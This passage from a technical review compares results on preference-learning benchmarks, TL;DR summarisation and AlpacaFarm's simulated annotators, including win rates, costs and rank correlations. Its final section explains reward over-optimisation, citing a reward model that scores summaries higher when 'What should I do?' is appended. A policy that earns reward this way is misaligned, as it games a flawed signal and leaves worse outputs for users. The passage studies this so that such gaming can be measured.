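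It also means the overall figure is an average over very different tests. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was right 51% of the time on one batch of validation labels, about the same as guessing, and 77% of the time on another. Two researchers who tested it on different parts of the set could therefore judge it quite differently. On news summaries, which the reward models were not trained on, the largest one was right 69% of the time, the same as on Reddit posts.

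The largest reward model was right on 80% of the pairs with a confidence rating of 1 and 77% of those with a rating of 9, but on under 60% of those with ratings of 4 or 6. The scale recorded both which summary was better and how sure the labeller was, so ratings of 1 and 9 are probably firm preferences for opposite summaries. Ratings near the middle would then be the doubtful ones, which would explain the model's lower accuracy there. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and were surprised that such pairs were easy.

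### Details that change the outcome

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, several of which concern how a summary ends. Models mark the end of an output with a special token, and programmers often reuse that token as padding to bring short texts up to a common length. Training ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns to end its summaries. Huang and colleagues used a separate token for padding.

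The end marker also affects the reward, because the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token. At other positions its output is almost always negative. If a summary reached the length limit without an end marker, Huang and colleagues replaced its score with −1. This keeps meaningless scores out of training and teaches the summarisation model to finish within the limit.

Huang and colleagues tested one detail, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening rescales each batch of rewards to a standard spread. With it, the models wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but the difference mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length. A reader who saw only the win rates might have credited a better algorithm for a gap that came from a line of code affecting summary length. Huang and colleagues support most of the other details by reasoning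 and by matching OpenAI's original code, so it is hard to know how much each contributes.

### Why the numbers cannot go in one league table

Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model beat the Reddit users' summaries 57% of the time, and Huang and colleagues' best PPO model beat them nearly 80% of the time. The two teams used the same dataset, and their models were about the same size. The difference is more than five times the gap between DPO and PPO in the first study. It could come from the judge, its instructions, the base model, the temperature or the quality of the PPO code, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

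*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested GRPO and RLOO with a reward model that also uses the internal activations of the model being trained and is updated as that model changes. GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several outputs for the same prompt, so they don't need the extra model that PPO trains to predict rewards. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) studied training on labels from small language models, with ordinary DPO on human labels as a baseline. The table shows the standard method from each paper, with the 2024 reproduction for reference.

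| Experiment | Base model | Summary to beat | Judge | Output limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, PPO | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Reddit user's | GPT-3.5 | 53 tokens | nearly 80% |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues, RLOO | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Reddit user's | GPT-4 | 50 tokens | 75.3% |
| Afzali and colleagues, DPO | OPT, 13 billion | Same model's after SFT | OpenAssistant reward model | 512 tokens | 57.0% |
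| Afzali and colleagues, DPO | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Same model's after SFT | OpenAssistant reward model | 512 tokens | 64.2% |

The rows of the table measure different things, so the last column does not show that reinforcement learning beats DPO by a wide margin. Against the Reddit users' summaries, the SFT model in the second row won 42.3% of comparisons, and RLOO raised this to 75.3%. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the RLOO model would beat its own SFT version about 81% of the time, so the same model could have a headline figure of 75% or 81%, depending on which summaries it is compared with.

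Even 81% can't sensibly be compared with the 57.0% and 64.2%. Those come from a reward model, which scores each summary separately, while an LLM judge is given both summaries together. The output limits also differ tenfold. The users' summaries are at most 48 tokens long, so a 50-token limit keeps a model close to the original task, but a 512-token limit lets it write something much longer.

The two DPO rows share a protocol, but they don't show that DPO works better on Qwen than on OPT, because each model is compared with its own SFT version. Afzali and colleagues point out that a strong SFT model leaves less room for improvement. A larger model can therefore write better summaries and still have a lower score.

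Neither 2026 paper gives the number of test prompts alongside its TL;DR win rates, and neither table has error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of a small gap could be chance. Afzali and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. In their OPT experiments, DPO on human labels scored 53.7%, 52.6%, 57.5% and 57.0% as the model grew from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. One run per size isn't enough to tell whether the small dips are due to chance.

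Some results can't go into such a table. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method designed to work even when preference labels are unreliable. The paper compares it directly on TL;DR with NashMD, which looks for a model that no other model can easily beat instead of maximising a reward. LLM judges preferred the new method in five of six configurations. If the two methods were equally good and the configurations independent, the new method would win at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Neither method can be ranked against RLOO or DPO either, because the comparisons don't share an opponent.

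A fair comparison with earlier work requires rerunning the earlier model under the new conditions. Huang and colleagues did this by testing OpenAI's released model in their own evaluation. Their claim to have outperformed it is much better supported than it would be if they had only compared their 80% with the 70% that Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model achieved with human judges.

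### What TL;DR is still good for

TL;DR remains convenient for comparing methods within one experiment. The texts are short, so runs take little enough compute for researchers to try several seeds and temperatures, and anyone can download models that have already been through SFT on the task. Huang, Xia and colleagues started every algorithm from the same downloaded model and gave each the same reward model and judge. Their updated reward model raised RLOO from 75.3% to 81.6% and GRPO from 75.2% to 81.0%. These gains are meaningful because the algorithms shared a setup, especially as the two gains are nearly the same size.

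The task may be too easy to separate good algorithms. In the same experiment, four standard ones (RLOO, GRPO, ReMax and REINFORCE++) all scored between 74.3% and 75.3%. The Reddit users' summaries are easy to beat, and when every method beats them on most posts, only the remaining posts can show which method is better.

A method's results on summaries also may not match its results elsewhere. Huang, Xia and colleagues tried a simpler variant that updates only the reward model's final scoring layer during training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions that grew out of AlpacaFarm, adding it to GRPO raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 25.6% to 27.8%. On TL;DR, it lowered GRPO's win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%.

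TL;DR's public human labels are perhaps its most durable part. Researchers can train different methods on the same human choices, and can also check an automatic annotator against those choices before relying on it. Afzali and colleagues trained small Qwen models as annotators and found that one with half a billion parameters matched the human label on 60.7% of TL;DR pairs, compared with 62.9% for one 14 times larger. Two of the original labellers agreed with each other only about 72% of the time, so neither figure is as low as it looks.

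## How does AlpacaFarm simulate human annotators?

The TL;DR labels are free to reuse, but they cover only summaries of Reddit posts. In early 2023, a researcher with a new method for training models on general instructions had to buy preference labels, which cost thousands of dollars and took days or weeks to collect. Researchers had little trust in automatic evaluation, so they had to pay people again to evaluate each new version of a method. Working code for existing methods was also scarce. Companies had published so little about their training that outsiders had only recently learned that Davinci003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruction-following series to use PPO. Its predecessor already worked well, so some people questioned how much reinforcement learning mattered. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to address the problems with labels, evaluation and code.

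AlpacaFarm is meant to be used much as robotics researchers use simulation to develop a controller before trying it on a real machine. A researcher tries many methods on cheap simulated labels, picks the best, and then trains a new model with that method on human labels. The paper states that the goal is "not to train a good model with simulated data". AlpacaFarm therefore works if methods rank the same in simulation as they do with people, regardless of how good the models trained on simulated labels are.

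Dubois and colleagues deliberately added noise to AlpacaFarm's simulated labels, because human labels are inconsistent and a method that does well on clean labels may do badly on messy ones. Adding noise would make little sense if the aim were to train the best possible model, which calls for the most accurate labels available. Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that trains models on AI feedback, adds no noise to that feedback.

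### One starting point for every method

AlpacaFarm uses the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 instructions with example responses. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of them into four parts and kept the rest for future use.

| Split | Instructions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 | Fine-tuning the base model on the example responses |
| Preference | 10,000 | Collecting a label on two outputs per instruction |
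| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Fresh instructions for methods such as PPO, which need only the reward model's scores |
| Validation | 2,000 | Development and tuning |

The base model is LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on the SFT split, then drew two outputs from it at temperature 1 for each instruction in the preference split. Both outputs in every pair therefore come from the starting model, so Zhang and Ranganath's limit on fine-tuning on preferred outputs applies. The TL;DR training pairs, by contrast, come from 47 pairings of sources.

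Each method then starts from the same SFT model and the same labelled pairs. The released code covers PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and Binary FeedME, with DPO added later. It also includes two methods that rely on marker tokens. Binary reward conditioning fine-tunes on both outputs in each pair, putting a marker before each to show whether it won, and then supplies the winning marker when the model is used. Quark applies the same idea to reward scores. It repeatedly samples outputs, groups them by score and trains on the top group, with a KL penalty.

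Dubois and colleagues had to modify PPO to get it to work. Standard code rescaled its training signal within each small group of outputs, which made training unstable, so they rescaled it over the whole batch. They also found that the extra model PPO uses to predict rewards worked much better when it started as a copy of the reward model instead of the SFT model. Without these changes, PPO would have been easy for a new method to beat.

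### Thirteen prompts in place of a crowd

The simplest simulated annotator is a single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues showed one in a talk. It starts with the model's goal, which is to "select the preferred output for a given instruction", followed by guidelines, a few worked examples, and then the instruction and the two outputs to compare. This annotator agreed with crowdworkers about as often as crowdworkers agreed with each other.

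The GPT-4 prompt was too consistent, however. Dubois and colleagues measured variability by checking how often one label differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of annotator. The figure was 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. Their prompts differ in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs presented at once and the answer format. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also include a length preference, one for long outputs and the other for short ones. All 13 annotators run at temperature 1, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on the same pair. The pool's variability was 26%, and most of the disagreement came from the choice of underlying model.

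The prompts date from different stages of the project, and apart from the two length preferences, their differences are mostly technical. I therefore expect the pool to imitate how much people disagree better than why they disagree. For example, nothing in the pool obviously corresponds to a crowdworker who dislikes a chatty tone.

ChatGPT often declined to choose between two outputs and gave replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". The researchers made words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely, and also had success asking for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false answer. Crowdworkers couldn't declare a tie, although they could mark an output as only slightly better. With GPT-4, the main problem was the cost of sending the worked examples with every query, so the researchers put up to five pairs of outputs in a single query.

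The approach assumes access to an annotator much stronger than the model being trained. GPT-4 met that condition for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but a company training the world's strongest model would have no stronger model to use as an annotator.

### One pair, from instruction to label

Suppose the instruction is "Tell me something about alpacas". The SFT model produces output A, which describes their wool, and output B, which describes them as living in the wild in Africa.

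The program first tosses a coin to decide whether to consult an annotator. On heads, it doesn't, and a second toss determines the label. On tails, it picks one of the 13 annotators, such as a ChatGPT prompt, and shuffles the two outputs, A and B, because simulated annotators tend to favour whichever comes first. If B comes first and ChatGPT gives a short explanation and answers "false" when asked whether the first output is better, the program stores the pair with A as the preferred output.

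Half of all training labels are thus coin tosses. Half of those match the verdict an annotator would have given anyway, so the procedure flips 25% of labels. If the pool would choose A 80% of the time, A wins the stored label with probability

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

Even when every annotator would choose A, the label favours A only 75% of the time. The flips raise the variability measure from 26% to 43%, so the simulated training labels are noisier than the human ones. Dubois and colleagues accepted this because the noise lets the simulator reproduce the over-optimisation they saw with human labels.

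The flips also shrink the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1, so a reward model that fitted the noisy labels exactly would never score two outputs further apart than that. Smaller reward differences need a weaker KL penalty. Dubois and colleagues chose a β of 0.002 for PPO in simulation and 0.02 with human labels, and they attribute such differences partly to the scale of the rewards. A tenfold gap seems too large for the flips alone to explain. A researcher who moves from simulated to human labels may be able to keep the same method, but has to tune β again.

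Flipping labels at random is also a crude model of human error, because it affects obvious choices as often as close ones. People mostly disagree about close pairs, as Gooding and Mansoor argued for TL;DR. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise on a set of safety-related dialogues, both at a nominal level of 40%. When the errors fell mainly on close pairs instead of evenly on all pairs, three methods designed to resist noise each lost just over 3 points of win rate, while ordinary DPO stayed at about 53%. The four methods ranked the same under both kinds of noise, but AlpacaFarm's evenly spread flips may somewhat overstate the benefit of methods designed to resist noise.

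### Why the evaluator leaves out the flips

For evaluation, AlpacaFarm uses the same 13 annotators without the coin tosses. Flips would turn a 60% win rate into 55%, because 15 of every 60 wins would become losses and only 10 of every 40 losses would become wins. In general, a win rate w becomes

25% + w/2

The methods keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink and cost more to measure. PPO's simulated win rate would go from 46.8% to about 48%, and the SFT model's from 36.7% to about 43%. The standard error on 805 instructions would still be about 1.8 points, so separating the two methods as clearly as before would take about 3,200 instructions. Coin tosses are free, so the average label would cost half as much, but the whole evaluation would still cost twice as much. On the original 805 instructions, two closely matched methods would also swap places by chance more often.

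### The 805 instructions

The evaluation set combines instructions from five public sources:

- 252 from the test set of Self-Instruct, a method for generating instruction data
- 188 from Open Assistant, an open chatbot project
- 156 from the test set for Koala, an academic chatbot
- 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness test set
- 80 from the test set for Vicuna, another academic chatbot

They include a request for help with handwriting, a question about free tools for checking the security of code, and a question about what would have happened if Turing had not broken the Enigma code.

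Dubois and colleagues chose this mixture to resemble what people had typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. They report that the demo received about 300,000 queries in March 2023, which they could not publish. To check the resemblance, they picked 200 of the queries by hand, leaving out any with personal information or unsafe content and any about the chatbot itself. They then had the simulated annotators evaluate 11 systems on both the mixture and the 200 queries. They report an R² of 0.97 between the two sets of win rates and a rank correlation of 0.90.

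The systems ranged from LLaMA without fine-tuning, which won 11% of comparisons on the evaluation set, to GPT-4, which won 79%. A range that wide makes a high R² easy to get, and the rank correlation still allows systems with similar win rates to rank in a different order on the two sets. The result also doesn't show whether people would agree with the simulated annotators, because the same simulated annotators judged both sets. It does suggest that the public instructions are a fair substitute for the private ones, at least for simple requests without follow-up questions.

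Dubois and colleagues chose Davinci003 as the comparison model because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support choosing a mid-ranking model. However, four of the 13 annotators also run on Davinci003 and tend to favour its outputs. This probably lowers every trained model's win rate a little, but it should affect the ranking less, because all the methods are compared with the same model and learn from the same data.

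### What a simulated experiment costs

Crowdworkers were paid about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. The simulated evaluator costs $12 per 1,000, and the training labels cost $6 per 1,000 because half of them are assigned at random.

| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training labels | $300 | $6 |
| 1,000 evaluation labels | $300 | $12 |
| Labelling the preference split | $3,000 | about $60 |
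| Evaluating one model on 805 instructions | $242 | about $10 |

A simulated training label therefore costs one-fiftieth as much as a human one. Dubois and colleagues put the feedback for a whole experiment at $70 and a matter of hours in simulation, compared with $3,150 and a matter of days with people.

Those ratios exclude the cost of computing. In their announcement of the project, Dubois and colleagues estimated that training the SFT and reward models cost about $63 and the best PPO run another $63, which brings the simulated experiment to just under $200. With human labels, the same experiment would cost about $3,300, roughly 17 times as much. The saving grows with each additional model a researcher tests, because evaluating it costs $10 with simulated annotators instead of $242 with human ones.

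### What researchers can still run

Researchers can no longer run the published annotators through OpenAI's public service because the company has withdrawn the models they used. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of shutdown dates, shows that it withdrew Davinci003, which four of the 13 annotators used, in January 2024. In September 2024 it withdrew the version of ChatGPT that Dubois and colleagues tested, and in March 2026 it withdrew their version of GPT-4. Researchers can use the same prompts with newer models, but they would then need to measure the pool's variability and its agreement with people again.

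Recent work that uses the AlpacaFarm name can differ considerably from the original. Zhu and colleagues use a large reward model as their standard of quality, flip 30% of the preference labels and start from newer models that are already instruction-tuned. With LLaMA 2, their DPO baseline has a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 46.8% for DPO in the original simulation. The base model, the judge and the noise all changed, so the ten-point difference is not evidence of progress in DPO.

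AlpacaFarm's human labels have remained more useful than its simulator. The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses the same instructions as AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, and its software package, *alpaca eval*, includes 20,000 human preferences on that set. Four people judged each of about 650 pairs of outputs. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses 648 released AlpacaFarm pairs, with 2,596 votes in total.

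## Do method rankings found with simulated annotators hold with real ones?

Dubois and colleagues tested whether AlpacaFarm ranks methods as people do by running the whole procedure twice. First, they used each method to train a model on the simulated annotators' noisy labels, and measured its win rate against Davinci003 with the simulated evaluator. Then they used each method to train a model on crowdworkers' labels for outputs from the same SFT model, and had crowdworkers compare its answers with Davinci003's.

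Each method therefore has two versions, and a difference between their win rates could come from the training labels, the judge or both. Six other systems in the comparison didn't use AlpacaFarm's preference labels, so only the judge changed for them. They were GPT-4, ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model called Davinci001, LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning, and two SFT models, SFT 10k and SFT 52k. SFT 10k is the starting point for every method, and SFT 52k was trained on all 52,000 example responses.

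### The crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five of the authors labelled a shared set of output pairs and chose 25 on which a majority agreed. Thirty-four applicants took these as a test, and the researchers kept the 16 who matched the authors' choices on more than 70% of the pairs. Someone guessing had about a 2% chance of passing, so the test was good at excluding careless workers, but it also favoured people who shared the authors' tastes.

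The researchers later dismissed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker was probably clicking at random, but screening people by their agreement with GPT-4 can only bring the human labels closer to those of a simulator built partly on GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues give the number of crowdworkers as 13 instead of 16 in their list of limitations. The dismissal explains only one of the three missing workers. The figure may be a mistake, since there were also 13 simulated annotators.

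The researchers asked workers to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, but ultimately to go by their own preference. This guidance was much looser than the coaching Stiennon and colleagues gave their TL;DR labellers. Workers received $0.25 per pair, or a median of $21 an hour. The researchers paid about $0.30 per pair, which is consistent with a platform fee. At that price, the $242 evaluation of each system covers only one person's judgement per instruction. Workers marked one output as only "slightly better" in about 18% of their labels, and the researchers counted these as ordinary wins.

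### The two rankings

The table gives each win rate with its standard error. The ranks cover the ten systems that both the simulated annotators and the crowdworkers evaluated.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 ± 1.4 | 69.8 ± 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 ± 1.7 | 52.9 ± 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 1.7 | 3 | 2 |
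| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 ± 1.7 | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 1.7 | 5 | 5 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 ± 1.7 | 40.7 ± 1.7 | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 44.3 ± 1.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 ± 1.7 | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 8 | 8 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 ± 1.5 | 32.5 ± 1.6 | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 6.5 ± 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| DPO | 46.8 ± 1.7 | not tested | | |
| Quark | 35.6 ± 1.7 | not tested | | |
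| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 ± 1.6 | not tested | | |

Dubois and colleagues summarise the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Four systems differ by one place each between the two rankings, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/990, or about 0.98. Among the six systems that the researchers built by fine-tuning LLaMA or sampling from the fine-tuned model, only the two SFT models swap places, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

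The very strong and very weak systems raise the first figure because they are easy to rank. Any sensible judge would put GPT-4 at the top and LLaMA without fine-tuning at the bottom. A system with the same rank in both lists adds nothing to the sum of d², but it increases n, which reduces the effect of the remaining errors. Adding GPT-4, Davinci001 and plain LLaMA to the six would raise the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 without adding information about alignment methods.

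Even among the six, two are SFT models that were not trained on preference labels. Only the other four, PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and Binary FeedME, used simulated labels in one pipeline and human labels in the other. These four rank in the same order in both pipelines, which is encouraging, but two random orderings of four methods would match one time in 24. The correlation across all ten systems is not a sensitive test of whether their order holds, because it would still have been 0.60 if people had ranked these four in reverse order and left the other systems where they were.

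The ranking also leaves out Davinci003, the comparison model. Davinci003 scores 50% against itself with any judge, which places it above PPO and best-of-1024 in simulation but below both with people. Including it would lower the correlation from 0.98 to 0.95. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a method has produced a better model than Davinci003, because the simulated and human results for PPO are opposite.

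### Gains over the shared SFT model

The next table gives each method's gain over SFT 10k.

| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

PPO's gain is nearly the same in simulation as with people, but this is partly luck, since each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points if we treat the win rates as independent. Expert iteration's gain is more than two standard errors above zero in simulation and well under one with people. Binary FeedME, which fine-tunes on the preferred outputs only, made no difference in simulation, while people thought it made the model clearly worse. A researcher using the simulator would still have been right to reject it, but would have underestimated how far it trailed PPO, which led by 10 points in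 simulation and 17 with people.

PPO and best-of-1024 are closer. PPO leads by 1.8 points with simulated annotators and 4.4 with human ones. The standard error of each gap is about 2.5 points, so neither lead is significant at the 5% level. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons would put the standard error at about 1.8 points, which makes the lead with human annotators significant but not the simulated one. PPO led with both kinds of annotator, but the simulated results alone were too weak to choose between the methods.

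The number of samples behind the human best-of-n figure is also unclear. Elsewhere, Dubois and colleagues rank best-of-16 second to PPO among the human-trained methods, with a win rate of 51%, which is also what the best-of-1024 figure rounds to.

These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which can be much larger than a few points, as in Huang and colleagues' failed PPO runs on TL;DR.

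### The two rank mismatches

The simulated annotators rated ChatGPT 14.6 points above PPO, while people rated PPO 2.2 points above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues don't consider this a major mistake by the simulated annotators, because the PPO model is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which they wouldn't expect to be much better than ChatGPT. They think ChatGPT did poorly with crowdworkers because they had asked it for short answers and the crowdworkers preferred longer ones. But the simulated annotators also preferred longer answers, so this doesn't explain why they liked ChatGPT so much more than people did.

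A likelier explanation is that the simulated annotators favoured their own model's outputs, since nine of the 13 ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Those two models both scored about 9 points higher in simulation than with people, while all six systems built from fine-tuned LLaMA scored lower. The gap between ChatGPT and PPO differed by about 17 points between simulation and people, or nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation even though each system moved by only one place. The simulator's rankings are safer to rely on for methods that share a base model than for models from different companies.

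The swap in rank between the two SFT models could easily be chance. Simulated annotators preferred SFT 52k by 2.5 points, while people preferred SFT 10k by 3.6. Neither lead reaches two standard errors. Dubois and colleagues did not expect the model with more training data to be much worse. The mismatch leaves it unclear whether the extra examples helped, but it is weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy.

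### Methods that crowdworkers never judged

Dubois and colleagues did not test Quark or binary reward conditioning on people because both had done badly during development. This was a sensible way to save money, but it means the experiment can't show whether Quark would have done well with human labels, or how often a good method does badly in simulation. Binary FeedME is the only preference method that scored below SFT 10k in simulation and was still tested on people.

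DPO is a more important omission because it tied with PPO for the highest simulated win rate among the preference methods. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO slightly ahead, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO did better across a range of preference datasets, even when both methods used the same models and initial training data. Its results come from a different suite of evaluations, so they don't show which method AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers would have preferred.

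### Can settings transfer as well as rankings?

For the human pipeline, Dubois and colleagues started from the ranges of settings that had worked in simulation and tuned again, which led to the tenfold difference in PPO's KL coefficient β. The matching ranks are therefore evidence about methods tuned separately for each kind of label. They don't show what would happen if a researcher trained on human labels with the best simulated configuration, whose KL penalty would be ten times too weak.

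The ranking may depend on how much tuning each method received. The researchers gave every method at least three tuning runs, and acknowledged that more careful tuning might change how PPO compares with expert iteration and Quark.

Retuning also reduces the savings from simulation. A researcher who tried ten values of β on human labels and had crowdworkers evaluate each resulting model would spend $2,420 on evaluation, nearly as much as the training labels cost. The simulated evaluator would cut this to about $100, but relying on it could lead the researcher to choose settings that suit the simulated annotators' preferences. Some settings seem to carry over. PPO worked best after roughly 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps in both pipelines, so a simulated run gives a reasonable idea of when to start checking the human one.

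### Agreement on single labels

Dubois and colleagues also compared individual verdicts, using the roughly 650 pairs with four human labels each. One person's verdict matched the majority of the other three 66% of the time. The simulated evaluator matched a majority of three people 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt 68%. With that many pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the differences are too small to rank the annotators with confidence.

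The human agreement rate of 66% is not a demanding standard for simulated annotators to match. Under the simple error model used earlier for TL;DR, it implies that each crowdworker chose the worse output about 26% of the time, compared with 17% for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers.

A person and a simulated annotator can also reach the same agreement rate for different reasons. If people's errors are mostly random, they tend to cancel out when several people vote, but a bias that the simulated annotators share does not. In AlpacaFarm, the majority of four simulated verdicts differed from the majority of four human verdicts on 38% of pairs. Two separate groups of four people would differ on about 28% under the same error model, so the remaining 10 points may reflect a real difference in taste. This estimate is rough, because the version of the simulator that randomly flips some verdicts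 differed on only 35% of pairs, even though random flips can't bring it closer to people.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the near-tie between 65% and 66%. It reports that when raters disagreed, combining their ratings into one label often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass people. AlpacaFarm's majority votes could have a similar problem. On a pair that divides people evenly, the majority vote of three annotators is random, so good and bad judges both score 50% on average. If half the pairs were like this, a ten-point difference between a judge and a person on the other half would shrink to five points overall.

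In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) examined 42 LLM judges on tests in eight languages used in India. They compared each judge and a held-out person with the same human average, because judges otherwise look better than they are. Dubois and colleagues similarly used a majority of three for both. On subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer. Agreement among simulated annotators is therefore weak evidence that they share people's preferences.

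### Why rankings can match when labels don't

Errors that affect all methods equally leave the ranking unchanged, but even a few that favour one method can reverse it. The documentation for *AlpacaEval* reports tests of a range of judges against AlpacaFarm's human labels, both on single pairs and on the ranking of nine models, so label agreement and ranking can be compared directly.

| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
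|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm's prompt | 66.4% | 0.85 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| Rule that always picks the longer output | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

One crowdworker agrees with the majority 65.7% of the time on this measure, and a rule that ignores what the outputs say comes within 4 percentage points of that. The rule agrees with people more often than ChatGPT does, but it ranks the models much worse. The documentation warns that with only nine models the correlations are "not very reliable".

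LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* also found that accuracy on single labels and rank correlation appear to measure different things. It suggests using accuracy for tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and rank correlation for tasks that rank models. AlpacaFarm uses its annotators for both kinds of task, so neither measure is enough to validate them. The end-to-end comparison provides evidence that label agreement can't.

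### How far the result extends

Dubois and colleagues noted that their instructions were simple, with no follow-up questions, that every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B, and that a small group of crowdworkers may not represent people in general. They did not expect these limits to make the simulator much less useful, but hoped to validate it on more datasets and base models.

AlpacaFarm's check on 200 real queries to the Alpaca demo tests only whether the choice of instructions affects the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.90, and much of the change in order could be noise, since a win rate near 40% on 200 instructions has a standard error of about 3.5 points and several of the systems' win rates differed by less than that.

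Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) later tested parts of the design with newer models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning and collected votes on the results from a large public platform, to find out which inexpensive tests of a reward model predict how much people will like the language model trained with it. AlpacaFarm similarly aims to predict human results from inexpensive experiments, but it compares methods rather than reward models. Frick and colleagues describe running the full process for every candidate as "prohibitively expensive", which helps explain why researchers still rely on substitutes.

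In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared human and LLM judgments of five approaches, using four base models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. People rated outputs for 100 English and 100 Chinese prompts. Their ranking, from best to worst, was the same in both languages: HDPO (the researchers' own preference method), SFT with equal weight for different kinds of conversation, ordinary SFT, the base model and DPO. Two LLM judges, one Qwen and one Llama, also generally rated both kinds of SFT above the base model and DPO, but they disagreed about HDPO. The Llama judge rated it close to the SFT models, while the Qwen judge gave it much lower scores for usefulness and for resemblance to human responses.

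Only the judge changed in that experiment, so it doesn't test whether methods rank the same after training on simulated and human labels. But it shows that newer judges can separate clearly good methods from clearly bad ones and still disagree about the one people rate highest. Human raters also put HDPO only about 0.1 points ahead of the next method, on a scale that runs to 5.

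## Do the benchmarks reveal when a method exploits its reward model?

AlpacaFarm's PPO models reached their best win rates early in training. Further training raised their reward scores but lowered their win rates. This is over-optimisation, where continuing to raise the reward model's score reduces real preference for the outputs.

A method can exploit its reward model because the model learns from a limited set of pairs and overrates some outputs. A method that searches for high scores finds both good outputs and overrated ones, and the overrated share grows as it searches harder. Stiennon and colleagues found one such error when they tested their TL;DR reward models on altered summaries. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a question is often a good one. On the subreddit r/tifu, people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added "What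 should I do?" to r/tifu users' own summaries, and the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the altered version the higher score about 66% of the time. A summarisation model trained against it could earn reward by adding the question to every summary.

Errors like this do more harm than random ones, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain. Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

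Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, outputs that score 2 points higher are 1 point better. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but it never becomes a loss. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the search moves away from the kind of output the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues expected errors of this kind to cause most of the falls they observed.

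### How far a method has searched

Researchers usually measure the extent of the search by the KL distance, which is the average of log[p(y) / p₀(y)] over the trained model's outputs. The KL penalty charges for the same quantity. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the distance follows directly from n:

log n − (n − 1)/n

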